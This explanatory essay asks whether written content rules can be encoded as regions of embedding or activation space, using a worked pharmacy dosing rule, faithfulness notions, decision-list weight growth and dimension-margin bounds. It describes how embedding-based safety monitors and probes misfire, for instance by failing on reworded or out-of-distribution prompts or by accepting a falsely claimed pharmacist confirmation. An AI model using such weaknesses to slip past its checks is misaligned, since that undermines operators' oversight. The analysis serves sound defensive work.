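# Can natural language rules be faithfully encoded as regions of embedding space?

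## What it means to encode a written rule as a region

Many AI products have written rules about what the system may say or help with, and they need a way to decide whether a rule applies to each message. In one family of methods, a model turns the message into a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with one dimension per number. The designer chooses a region of that space to represent the rule, and a message counts as breaking the rule if its point falls inside the region.

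The main reason to encode a written rule as a region is to reduce cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking a second language model to read every message can double the cost, while geometric checks matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind now uses such checks in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These checks learn their regions from labelled examples. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the written rule more literally, computing a geometric object from the policy's wording and then adjusting it on labelled cases. Neither paper settles whether a region can capture everything an English sentence expresses, including negation, exceptions and dependence on who is asking and why.

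### From text to vector

An embedding is a vector that a model, called an encoder, computes to represent a text. Google's *Embeddings*, which documents two current encoders, gives their default output as 3,072 numbers, whether the input is a short question or several pages. Encoders are trained so that texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The documentation's sample sentences are "What is the meaning of life?", "What is the purpose of existence?" and "How do I bake a cake?", and a useful encoder places the first two closer to each other than to the third.

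An activation is also a vector, but it comes from inside a language model that is running for another purpose. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates one vector per token. A message of twenty tokens therefore produces twenty activations at every layer, and the designer has to choose a layer and a way to combine its activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the activations of the last eight tokens, in models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. Activations require no extra computation if the model is already answering the message.

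The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the sum by the product of the lengths gives 24 / 25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors don't affect the result, so (30, 40) and (4, 3) also give 0.96.

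### From vector to verdict

A region check has two more steps. The first reduces the vector, x, to a score. The score may be the cosine similarity to a stored example of a forbidden sentence, as in commercial similarity guardrails, or a weighted sum, w · x + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes such a sum from activations. The second step compares the score with a threshold. In Gemini's case, if the score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of simply continuing its answer.

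The threshold in this procedure implicitly defines a region, which *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding* (Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, 2018) explicitly defines as the set of all points whose score lies on the accepted side of the threshold. A threshold on a weighted sum gives a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A cosine threshold gives a cone around the stored example. Thresholds on several weighted sums together give a polytope, the overlap of several half-spaces. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) fits a polytope to a language model's activations, treats the inside as the safe set, and steers activations that leave it back in. PolicyMem stores each policy as a low-dimensional subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue through the origin) and scores a message and its reply from 0 to 1 by how much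 of their joint vector lies in that subspace. Another learned module combines the scores for all policies into one verdict.

The choice of score can change which vectors count as violations. Suppose a linear check scores each vector x as w·x + b, with w = (1, −1) and b = 0, and flags any score above 0 as a violation. It flags (4, 3), which scores 1, but not (3, 4), which scores −1. A cosine check built around (4, 3) with a threshold of 0.9 would flag both, because their cosine similarity is 0.96.

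A message has many activations, but the check needs a single score. Averaging the scores preserves the geometry, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the average vector. But averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document, and Kramár and colleagues got better results on long inputs by using the highest-scoring tokens instead. In the simplest version of that design, one token inside the region is enough to flag the whole message.

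### The pharmacy rule

An online pharmacy might give its assistant this rule: "Do not tell a customer how much of a prescription medicine to take, unless a pharmacist has confirmed the prescription." Real policies have the same structure. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from offering AI tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Both rules combine a prohibition, a subject and an exception, and the exception depends on something a human professional does, possibly outside the conversation.

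Suppose the check reads the customer's messages and should flag any that the assistant could not answer as asked without breaking the rule. Six messages are the test cases. Warfarin is a prescription blood thinner, and no pharmacist has confirmed anything unless the message mentions it.

| Case | Message | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain violation | "Tell me how many warfarin tablets to take tonight." | Flag |
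| Rewording | "What is the right dose of my blood thinner for this evening?" | Flag |
| Negated request | "Do not tell me how many warfarin tablets to take tonight." | Allow |
| Exception | "The pharmacist has confirmed my prescription. Tell me how many warfarin tablets to take tonight." | Allow |
| Other context | "Translate into Spanish: 'Tell me how many warfarin tablets to take tonight.'" | Allow |
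| Alarming vocabulary | "Your liquorice drops are lethal, I could overdose on them. Which aisle?" | Allow |

The wording of these messages is a poor predictor of the verdicts. The rule allows the negated request, the exception and the translation, even though each contains all nine words of the plain violation. It forbids the rewording, which shares no words with the plain violation. A filter based on lexical overlap, the share of words two texts have in common, would get four of the five comparisons with the plain violation wrong.

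The liquorice message tests for a different weakness, the tendency to flag benign text that sounds harmful. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests and ran them on prompts from other sources. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. This happened even though the training set included alarming words in both safe and unsafe prompts to prevent it.

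The table covers only the case where the confirmation is real, but a customer can type the exception message when no pharmacist has confirmed anything. The encoder receives the same text in both cases and computes the same vector, so any region gives the same verdict, while the rule requires opposite ones. To make the verdict depend on the fact rather than the customer's claim, a designer has to add the pharmacy's own record to the text before encoding it, or look the record up separately.

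### What "faithful" means

Encoding a rule as a region has a precise meaning in research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about things and the relations between them. In the framework of Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, each thing is a point, each category or relation is a region, and each rule constrains how the regions are arranged. For example, "no husband is a wife" requires two regions that do not overlap, and "every X is a Y" requires the region for X to lie inside the region for Y. The regions represent the rules properly if the facts read off them are consistent with the rules and include all the rules' consequences. The constraints must also hold at every point of the space, including points that don't yet represent anything, because new things will be added later. The same condition applies to messages, because nobody can list them all in advance.

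Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, divide the ideal into separate properties:

- Entailment closure: everything that follows from the rules holds in the regions.
- Weak faithfulness: everything that holds in the regions is consistent with the rules.
- Strong faithfulness: everything that holds in the regions follows from the rules.

A pharmacy check might flag every message about warfarin, including "Do you stock warfarin?" This check has entailment closure for warfarin, because it catches every warfarin request that the rule forbids. It is also weakly faithful, because the rule does not mention stock questions, so flagging one does not contradict it. It is not strongly faithful, because nothing in the rule implies that stock questions should be flagged. A check with both entailment closure and strong faithfulness would match the rule exactly. *Faithful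 Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings* (2024) describes the same ideal, which is to capture every given rule and no rule that the given ones do not imply.

This is a demanding standard even for rules in formal logic. Bourgaux and colleagues examined nine region-based methods and found that none of those with a working implementation satisfied the faithfulness properties. The two that did best existed only as theory. The strictest version of the standard is also not always desirable. Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023), in *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*, point out that an embedding that is strongly faithful about individual facts can never predict a new one, since it contains only the facts it started with. They want strong faithfulness for the general rules but not for the facts. Similarly, a message check has to judge messages that appear in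 no list.

An English rule differs from these formal ones in two ways. First, the designer of a knowledge-graph embedding can move the points until the regions fit, but the user of an existing encoder has to take the points where the encoder puts them. Second, nobody has written down the consequences of the pharmacy rule, and two pharmacists might disagree about whether "How far apart should I take them?" is a question about how much to take. The working definition therefore has to be stated in terms of cases. A region is faithful if it classifies every case as the rule does, however the case is worded.

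The definition has two consequences that are easier to test. The verdict must change when a minimal edit (one or two words) changes what the rule requires, as between "Tell me" and "Do not tell me", and it must stay the same when only the wording changes. Testing either consequence on a pair of messages requires knowing whether the two verdicts should agree, but not which verdict is right. Passing only one kind of test proves little, because a check that flags every message would pass every rewording test.

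Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, test encoders against the same two demands, without using regions. They add a harmless word such as "the" to one copy of a sentence and "not" to another, then measure how similar each copy's embedding is to the original's. With a good encoder, adding "the" should barely change the embedding, and adding "not" should change it more. They then compute the overlap between the two distributions of similarities, from 0 (fully distinct) to 1 (identical). A Dutch encoder scored 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of skills. The widely used MPNet encoder scored 0.98 on English survey questions, so by this measure the effects of adding "not" and adding "the" were nearly indistinguishable.

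That is a warning about some encoders, but it doesn't yet show whether regions can encode rules. A vector can move a long way and stay inside a region, or move slightly and cross its boundary, as with (4, 3) and (3, 4) above, so the distance it moves doesn't determine whether it leaves. Keuren and colleagues themselves note that cosine similarity can miss a change confined to one dimension among several hundred.

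A good benchmark average does not establish faithfulness either. PolicyMem had an average F1 of 0.89 on unsafe replies across five safety benchmarks, the best of the systems compared (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect). That average measures agreement with the labels on the benchmarks' examples. It doesn't show whether adding "not" to a message flips the verdict.

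### Information, shape and new text

The pharmacy check may wrongly flag the negated request for any of three reasons. The vector may not contain the information about the negation, a simple region may be unable to pick that information out, or the examples used to position the region may have left it in a place that doesn't work for new text. Each problem needs a different repair, so it helps to consider them separately.

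If an encoder gave "Tell me" and "Do not tell me" exactly the same vector, no region could separate them. Exact ties are rare, however, and without them a region can always be built for a finite list of messages by putting a tiny ball around the vector of each message to be flagged, though such a region is just a lookup table. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert meet the same difficulty in the formal setting, where allowing arbitrary functions of the vectors makes the task almost trivial. They concentrate on convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, partly because without such a restriction a region learned from few examples will fit those examples and little else.

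An embedding can also contain information in a form that a simple region cannot capture. For example, an encoder might output only two numbers: the first is 1 if the message contains "not", and the second is 1 if it contains "fail to". Four openings to the warfarin request illustrate the problem.

| Opening | Vector | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me" | (0, 0) | Flag |
| "Do not tell me" | (1, 0) | Allow |
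| "Fail to tell me" | (0, 1) | Allow |
| "Do not fail to tell me" | (1, 1) | Flag |

The two numbers determine the verdict, but no half-space classifies all four vectors correctly. The midpoint of the two flagged vectors is (0.5, 0.5), and so is the midpoint of the two allowed ones, so no straight line can separate the two pairs. A diagonal strip between two parallel lines separates them.

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information because, as Tsatsos acknowledges, a linear probe on one layer can miss what the model encodes non-linearly or spreads across layers. Keuren and colleagues measure embeddings without any classifier to avoid the opposite mistake, which is to credit the vector with work done by a powerful classifier on top of it.

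A region that separates the examples used to build it may still fail on new messages. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and that varied training data only partly helped. Tsatsos's probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on held-out prompts from the same collection as the training data, but only 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from other sources. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new one, because the new prompts received lower scores overall. The boundary was in the wrong place even in the best of the four models, where most of the ranking had survived.

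## Choosing the shape of the region and the number of dimensions

If no two texts share a vector, the lookup-table construction works for every possible text, not just a finite list of messages. The region is the set of all forbidden texts' vectors, and it matches the rule exactly as long as the verdict depends only on the text. Such a region exists no matter how many exceptions the rule has, so a designer learns almost nothing from knowing that one exists.

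Such a region is useless in practice because the designer would already need the right verdict on every possible text to list its points. Because those points are isolated, a rounding difference in the last digit of a vector could also move a forbidden text outside the region. The practical question is whether a simple region works, one that a designer can learn from a modest number of examples and that gives the same verdict when a vector moves slightly.

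Studies that reconstruct texts from their embeddings suggest that the starting assumption is reasonable for short messages. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters, slightly longer than most of the pharmacy messages, from their vectors alone. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which outputs 1,536 numbers, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones word for word, ignoring capitals. With GTR-base, an older encoder, they recovered 14.8% and 11.1%. In 2023, Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% of 32-token passages in their most favourable setting.

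An exact match means the vector held enough information to determine every word, including any "not", although stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" are also easy to guess. Failures are harder to interpret, because the missing words may be absent from the vector or just hard to extract. So a short message's vector often contains the wording a rule depends on, but a simple boundary may still be unable to use it.

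### What each shape can express

| Shape | A vector x is inside if | Suits rules such as | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | it lies within a fixed distance of a centre | "anything like this example" | The overlap of two balls is not a ball |
| Half-space | w · x exceeds a threshold | "this feature, unless that one outweighs it" | A strong feature can drown out an exception |
| Polytope | it passes several half-space tests | "this and this and this" | It may need a very large number of faces |
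| Cone | its direction is right, whatever its length | "this topic, however strongly expressed" | Its natural opposite leaves some vectors undecided |
| Subspace | it is a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors | "any mixture of these aspects" | It contains −x whenever it contains x |

For vectors of length 1, which many encoders output, three of these shapes coincide. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so a cosine threshold of 0.9 is the same test as a ball of radius √0.2 (about 0.45). The cosine also equals the weighted sum a · x, where a is the stored example, so the similarity check is also a half-space test, which makes it a linear classifier whose weights come from one example.

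Similarity checks handle exceptions poorly. Suppose the first number in a vector means "asks for a dose", the second "mentions a pharmacist's confirmation" and the third "mentions the weather". The plain violation is (1, 0, 0). Adding the confirmation gives (1, 1, 0), which lowers the cosine with the plain violation from 1 to 0.71. Adding a remark about the weather instead gives (1, 0, 1) and lowers the cosine by the same amount, so no similarity threshold can separate the two messages. Learned weights could separate them by being negative for the confirmation and zero for the weather.

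Rules combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", so it helps to choose a shape of region that these operations preserve. The overlap of two convex regions, which represents "and", is always convex. But Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter note in *Cone Semantics for Logics with Negation* that the union of two convex regions ("or") and the complement of one ("not") may not be convex. The half-space is an exception for "not", because everything on the other side of its flat boundary is also a half-space.

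Özçep and colleagues avoid the problem by representing a concept's negation as the polar cone, which contains every vector at an angle of at least 90 degrees to all the vectors in the concept's cone. If a concept occupies the quadrant of the plane where both numbers are positive or zero, its negation occupies the quadrant where both are negative or zero. The vector (1, −1) is in neither, so it is undecided. This is an advantage for an incomplete database, which can then leave a question open. A message check could send undecided messages to a human reviewer, but a rule that settles every case leaves no message undecided.

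Cones and subspaces can also violate the ordinary laws of logic. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023) describes quantum embedding, which provides "and", "or" and "not" on vectors but loses the distributive law. For example, suppose the horizontal axis of a plane stands for "the patient is an adult", the vertical axis for "the patient is a child" and a diagonal line through the origin for "the message asks for a dose". The smallest subspace that contains both axes is the whole plane, so "dose and (adult or child)" is the diagonal. But the diagonal meets each axis only at the origin, so "(dose and adult) or (dose and child)" contains only the origin. Two equivalent wordings of one rule would therefore produce different regions, one covering every dose request and the other covering none.

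Özçep and colleagues restore the law by allowing only cones aligned with the axes, where each coordinate must be non-negative, non-positive, zero or unrestricted. However, *Orthologics for Cones* (2020) notes that aligned cones need more dimensions than cones that can be placed at any angle.

### The rules in numbers

A half-space is enough to encode the pharmacy rule if the vector has the right features. Let x be 1 if the answer would give a dose and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if a pharmacist has confirmed the prescription and 0 otherwise. The half-space x − y > 0.5 classifies all four cases correctly, because it contains only the case where the answer would give a dose without a pharmacist's confirmation.

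| Case | (x, y) | x − y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dose, no confirmation | (0, 0) | 0 | Allow |
| Dose, no confirmation | (1, 0) | 1 | Flag |
| No dose, confirmation | (0, 1) | −1 | Allow |
| Dose and confirmation | (1, 1) | 0 | Allow |

The nearest cases lie 0.35 from the boundary, and no other flat boundary has a larger margin. So a linear check can handle a single exception.

Real features vary in strength, however, and a half-space lets a high value on one feature outweigh the other. A long message that asks about doses three times might have the vector (3, 1), which scores 2. The check would flag it because the confirmation only lowers the score, even though the "unless" in the pharmacy rule fully exempts confirmed messages. The polytope "x above 0.5 and y below 0.5" would allow the message because it tests for the confirmation separately.

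Another example is the rule "Adult doses only for adults, child doses only for children." Let a be 1 for an adult dose and 0 for a child dose, and let p be 1 for an adult patient and 0 for a child. In (a, p) coordinates, the violations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the permitted cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1). As with "Do not fail to tell me", the two pairs share a midpoint, so no half-space can separate them. A strip that allows messages where a and p differ by less than 0.25 does separate them. It also works if a teenage category is added at 0.5, since it allows a teenage dose for a teenager, (0.5, 0.5), but not for a child, (0.5, 0).

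Adding the product a × p to the vector as a third feature would make the rule linear again, because a + p − 2ap would equal 1 for both violations and 0 for both permitted cases. Whether a half-space is enough therefore depends on which combinations of features the encoder has already computed.

A small test can miss this problem in high dimensions. A half-space in 3,072 dimensions can reproduce any assignment of verdicts to 3,073 texts, as long as their vectors don't all lie in a lower-dimensional flat surface. Classifying a few hundred training messages correctly is therefore no evidence that the boundary follows the rule.

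Some rules are easier to encode by what they permit than by what they forbid. Under "Two to four tablets are allowed", the permitted numbers form an interval, which is convex. The forbidden numbers include 1 and 5 but not their midpoint, 3, so they do not form a convex set. A list of unrelated prohibitions is also easier to encode this way, because a text is acceptable only if it avoids all of them. This favours making the polytope the safe set, as *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* does.

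For the pharmacy rule, the forbidden set is the convex one. It is the corner "dose and no confirmation", and the permitted set is L-shaped. If a policy contains both the pharmacy rule and the tablet rule, neither its forbidden set nor its permitted set is convex, so the designer needs a separate region for each rule and some logic to combine the verdicts.

### Chains of exceptions

Policies often have exceptions to their exceptions. For example, when a message asks for a dose, the assistant must refuse unless a pharmacist has confirmed the prescription. Even then, it must refuse if the customer is pregnant, unless a specialist has approved the dose. If the manufacturer has recalled the batch, it must refuse in any case. This kind of rule is called a decision list. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced decision lists and showed how to learn them efficiently from examples. The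 assistant checks the conditions in order of priority, here starting with the recall. The first condition that holds determines the verdict, and a default applies if none does.

A half-space can represent any decision list. In this case, each message starts with a score of 1, each condition that holds adds its weight, and the message is flagged if the total exceeds 0.5.

| Condition | Effect | Weight |
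|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist has confirmed | Allow | −1 |
| Customer is pregnant | Flag | +1 |
| Specialist has approved | Allow | −2 |
| Manufacturer has recalled the batch | Flag | +3 |

These weights give the correct result for all sixteen combinations. For example, a confirmed prescription for a pregnant customer with specialist approval scores 1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −1, so the assistant may answer. These are the smallest whole-number weights that work. A fifth condition would need −5 and a sixth +8, because each weight has to outweigh all the earlier weights of the opposite sign combined. From the third condition on, the size of each weight is the sum of the sizes of the previous two, so the sizes are Fibonacci numbers.

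The growing weights shrink the margin. For a rule with one exception, the best margin is 0.5. With five alternating conditions it is 0.08, and with ten it is 0.007, so a tiny error in one feature can reverse the verdict. Klivans and Servedio state in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* that any list of k conditions can be written as a linear threshold rule, but that the weights can grow exponentially with k. They cite a 1994 proof by Beigel that, for a list whose verdicts alternate, every flat boundary requires this exponential growth.

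The weights grow because the conditions have opposite effects and can occur in any combination. If a pharmacist, a doctor or a nurse could each confirm the prescription, a weight of −1 for each would be enough. If each condition could arise only when all the earlier ones held, alternating weights of −1 and +1 would work, because the score would switch between 1 and 0.

A curved boundary of degree d also helps, because it can use products of up to d features, as a × p did above. Podolskii and Proskurin (2022), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists*, proved that a list of n conditions then needs a total weight of at most about 2 to the power n/d², up to a constant in the exponent. Together with Beigel's lower bound, this settles the trade-off between degree and total weight for small d. Doubling the degree cuts the exponent to about a quarter, but the number of products rises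 quickly. An embedding with 3,072 numbers has about 4.7 million products of two numbers.

The list is also harder to learn as a single weighted sum. In Klivans and Servedio's comparison, the standard method for doing this needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k, while algorithms that learn the list as a list need a number proportional to k times the number of available features. A designer who already knows the exceptions may therefore do better to check them one at a time.

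### Which sets of rules convex regions can represent

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert studied the same question for whole sets of formal rules. In their framework, Anna treats Ben if Anna's vector and Ben's vector, joined end to end, form a longer vector that falls inside the region for "treats". As with categories, one relation implies another if its region lies inside the other's.

Several popular knowledge-graph embeddings fail this test on simple rules. TransE represents a relation as a shift from one thing's vector to the other's. Suppose a wife's spouse is a husband, every wife has a husband, and nobody is both a wife and a husband. Let w be a wife's vector and h her husband's, so that w = h + r for some permitted shift r. Applying the same shift to w gives the position of a wife's spouse, so w + r must also be in the region for husbands. But w lies exactly halfway between h and w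 + r. If the region for husbands is convex, it contains w too, which would make every wife a husband, so the three rules can hold only if there are no wives.

DistMult, ComplEx and SimplE fail differently. They score a pair of things by multiplying the two vectors through a matrix of weights, and Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert proved that one relation can imply another only if their matrices are proportional. If "mother of", "brother of" and "cousin of" each imply "relative of", then, apart from degenerate cases, at least one of the three must also imply another, for example making every brother a cousin. Yet ComplEx and SimplE can represent any finite list of facts, so a model that can store the right facts can't necessarily represent the rules behind them.

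Arbitrary convex regions do much better, because they can exactly represent any set of "quasi-chained" rules that has a finite model, meaning a finite set of facts that satisfies all the rules. In a quasi-chained rule, each condition shares at most one variable with the conditions before it. For example, in "X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z", the two conditions share only Y. The proof gives each entity its own dimension and makes each relation the smallest convex region that contains its known pairs.

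"No pair can both suit and clash" is not quasi-chained, because its two conditions share both variables. In the dosing rule, for example, suppose adult doses suit adults and child doses suit children, while the mismatched pairs clash. The joined vectors of the suitable pairs then have the same midpoint as those of the clashing pairs. Convex regions for "suits" and "clashes" would both contain that midpoint, so they would overlap. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because joining two vectors end to end never creates a feature for their combination.

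Even rules that convex regions can represent may need many dimensions. For example, there might be patients who take each possible pair of three drugs, and a rule that nobody may take all three. Intervals on a line can't represent this rule, because three intervals that overlap in pairs always share a point. In a plane, three convex regions can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert extend the example to n drugs, where the regions need at least n − 1 dimensions.

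*Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings* strengthens the positive result by proving that convex regions can represent every consequence of a set of rules and nothing else, for rules of three forms: "whatever is both A and B is C", "whatever is related to an A is a B" and "every A is related to some B". The proof places each thing at a corner of a high-dimensional cube, with a coordinate of 1 for every category it belongs to. The smallest convex region containing a set of corners contains no other corners, so making a region convex adds no unwanted members. Fifty categories and ten relations take more than 10,000 dimensions. The three forms exclude negation, so the theorem does not cover rules with "unless".

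Practical methods use simpler regions because a general convex polytope needs exponentially many parameters, as Charpenay and Schockaert (2024) point out in *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings*. Their comparison of regions built from hexagons and from octagons shows that a small change in shape can change which rules a region can represent. With hexagons, if Anna is Ben's sibling and Ben is Anna's, then Anna must be her own sibling. Octagons avoid this problem and can represent any set of facts and a large class of rules.

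All of the positive results assume that the points can be placed freely, but the user of an existing encoder can't choose where they go. The encoder may not put "dose" and "confirmed" on separate axes or texts at the corners of a cube, so a proof that some placement works doesn't show that a given encoder's placement does. A proof that no placement works would apply to every encoder, but the dosing result covers only pairs of separately computed vectors. An encoder that reads the whole message at once could compute a feature for "the dose does not suit the patient". Designers can also retrain the encoder, but whether that works depends on the training examples, not on the theorem.

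### How many dimensions a set of rules needs

A deployed check usually has to enforce many rules with one encoder. The rules and texts can be arranged in a table with a row for each rule and a column for each text, where an entry is 1 if the text breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Each rule gets a unit vector w and each text a unit vector x, chosen so that w · x is positive for every 1 in the table and negative for every 0. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which such vectors exist. The margin is the largest m for which w · x is at least m for every 1 and at most −m for every 0.

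A few dimensions can be enough to encode a set of rules exactly but leave almost no margin for error. Suppose each rule forbids exactly one text, the texts are spaced evenly around a unit circle, and each rule has the same vector as the text it forbids. With a threshold just below 1, two dimensions are enough for any number of texts (three if the threshold has to be zero). But with 10 texts, the highest-scoring text that each rule allows scores 0.81, which leaves a margin of about 0.1. With 1,000 texts, that score rises to 0.99998 and the margin falls to 0.00001.

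Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied the equivalent problem in search, with queries in place of rules. They asked how many dimensions an encoder needs if every set of k texts out of n must have a query that picks out exactly that set with margin γ. Any two query vectors must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. Only a limited number of such balls fit into the space, so the encoder needs at least log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ) dimensions, where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k texts.

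They also skipped the encoder and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers for every pair of texts. With 100 texts, the fit needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound requires only 4. They extrapolated that 3,072 dimensions would stop being enough at about 107 million texts.

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They restate an older result that the sign rank is at most 2k + 1 if each row contains at most k ones. Five dimensions are therefore enough in principle for all pairs from any number of texts, so the trend that Weller and colleagues measured partly reflects the limits of their training procedure. Bangachev and colleagues succeeded in far fewer dimensions with a different training objective. But the guaranteed margin in 2k + 1 dimensions is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for pairs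 from 1,000 texts, far below the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

Their main theorem shows that, for any table, an encoder can nearly match the best margin possible in unlimited dimensions while using a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules or texts, whichever is smaller. If each row has at most k ones, the number of dimensions is on the order of k × log n.

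However, the best possible margin can be small. Suppose each text has its own dimension and each rule's vector points equally towards the k texts it forbids. Those texts score 1/√k and the others score 0, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of 1/(2√k). Bangachev and colleagues proved that no arrangement gives an appreciably larger margin if the table contains every set of k texts and k is a small fraction of n. This result affects how to interpret Weller and colleagues' figures, which assume a margin of 0.1.

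| | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum dimensions for margin 0.1, 10,000 texts | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| Minimum dimensions for margin 0.1, 1 million texts | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| Best margin in any number of dimensions | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

The figures for k = 100 and k = 1,000 assume a margin that no encoder can reach in any number of dimensions. At the attainable margin of 0.05, the same formula gives a minimum of 335 dimensions for 100 texts out of a million, well below the size of current embeddings. The shrinking margin is therefore a more serious problem here than the number of dimensions.

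Sparse rows are a reasonable assumption for search, where each query has only a few relevant documents, but not for safety rules. The pharmacy rule forbids every unconfirmed dose request in every wording, and a rule such as "Reply only to messages in English" might cover half of all texts. The number k then grows with n, so a bound of k × log n dimensions becomes too large to be useful.

Dense rules are not necessarily hard to encode, because a policy never contains a rule for every possible set of texts. With fifty rules, a text's vector could have fifty entries, each 1/√50 if the text breaks that rule and −1/√50 if it doesn't. Each rule could then be checked from the sign of its own entry, with a margin of 0.14 for any number of texts. Policies may also be sparse by message, since most messages break few rules or none. The bound on sign rank applies to rows and columns alike, so if no message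 breaks more than three rules, the sign rank is at most seven. But both arguments again assume that the vectors can be chosen freely. The fifty-entry vector requires an encoder that has already determined whether the text breaks each rule, so it is another form of the trivial region.

### One vector or several

Some tables need many dimensions even with free placement. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) examined rules that require several conditions at once, each of which a text can satisfy in several ways. An example is "Names a prescription medicine and asks for an amount", since there are many medicines and many ways to ask. They constructed a family of such rules with m conditions. The number of dimensions must grow exponentially with m if each text has one vector, but if each text and each rule has several vectors, their total size needs to grow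 only as a power of m.

In this scheme, the rule has one vector per condition. The check compares each of these with all the text's vectors, keeps the best match score, and averages those scores across the conditions. If the scores are scaled so that a satisfied condition contributes 1 and an unsatisfied one contributes 0, a text that meets all three conditions of a rule scores 1 and a text that misses any of them scores at most 0.67, so a threshold of 0.83 separates the two. A very strong match on one condition can't compensate for the absence of another, as it could in the half-space for the pharmacy rule.

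The theorem applies to an encoder that must handle every rule in the family, and its constants are very large, with each basic feature in a rule drawn from a block of about 24 million candidates. It therefore gives no practical limit for a policy with a few dozen rules. The paper's benchmark, ANDOR, is more informative about current models. It contains 50,000 products and shopping queries with several required attributes, along with near misses that violate only a few of those requirements. Without special training, systems with several vectors per text did 2 to 10 times better than single-vector systems. After special training, they did about twice as well. The gap persisted in a model whose developers had trained both kinds of output together. An earlier benchmark by Weller and colleagues had shown a similar gap, but later work closed much of it with further training.

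A language model's activations already provide one vector per token, so a safety check could use the same method, with one probe for each condition and the highest score over all tokens for each probe. Exceptions such as "no pharmacist has confirmed" are difficult because they depend on something being absent, and the highest score only detects that something is present. A message that never mentions a pharmacist has no token for the missing confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues' construction can handle absent features because it gives each text an explicit vector for every feature the text lacks.

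## Building the region from the rule's wording, example phrases or labelled cases

An existing encoder fixes where the messages' vectors go, so its user can choose only where to put the region. Current systems base that choice on example phrases, labelled cases or the policy's own text. For the pharmacy, the phrases might be a few sample dose requests, and the labelled cases might be thousands of past messages that staff have marked "flag" or "allow". Only the systems that use the policy's text feed the rule itself to the encoder. The main system of that kind also trains on labelled cases, so it is hard to tell how much the rule's wording contributes.

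### Lists of example phrases

Phrase lists take the least work, and several companies sell gateways that use them. A gateway is a program that sits between an application and a language model and can block a message before the model receives it. The operator enters denied phrases, allowed phrases or both. The gateway stores an embedding of each phrase, then embeds every incoming message and computes its cosine similarity to each stored embedding.

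API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes how one such gateway, AISIX, screens messages. AISIX blocks a message if its similarity to any denied phrase reaches the deny threshold. If the operator has also listed allowed phrases, AISIX also blocks a message if its similarity to every allowed phrase is below the allow threshold. With both lists, the permitted region is therefore everything in at least one allowed cone and no denied cone. With enough phrases, such a region could follow a complicated boundary, but API7's examples have only two denied phrases and three allowed ones.

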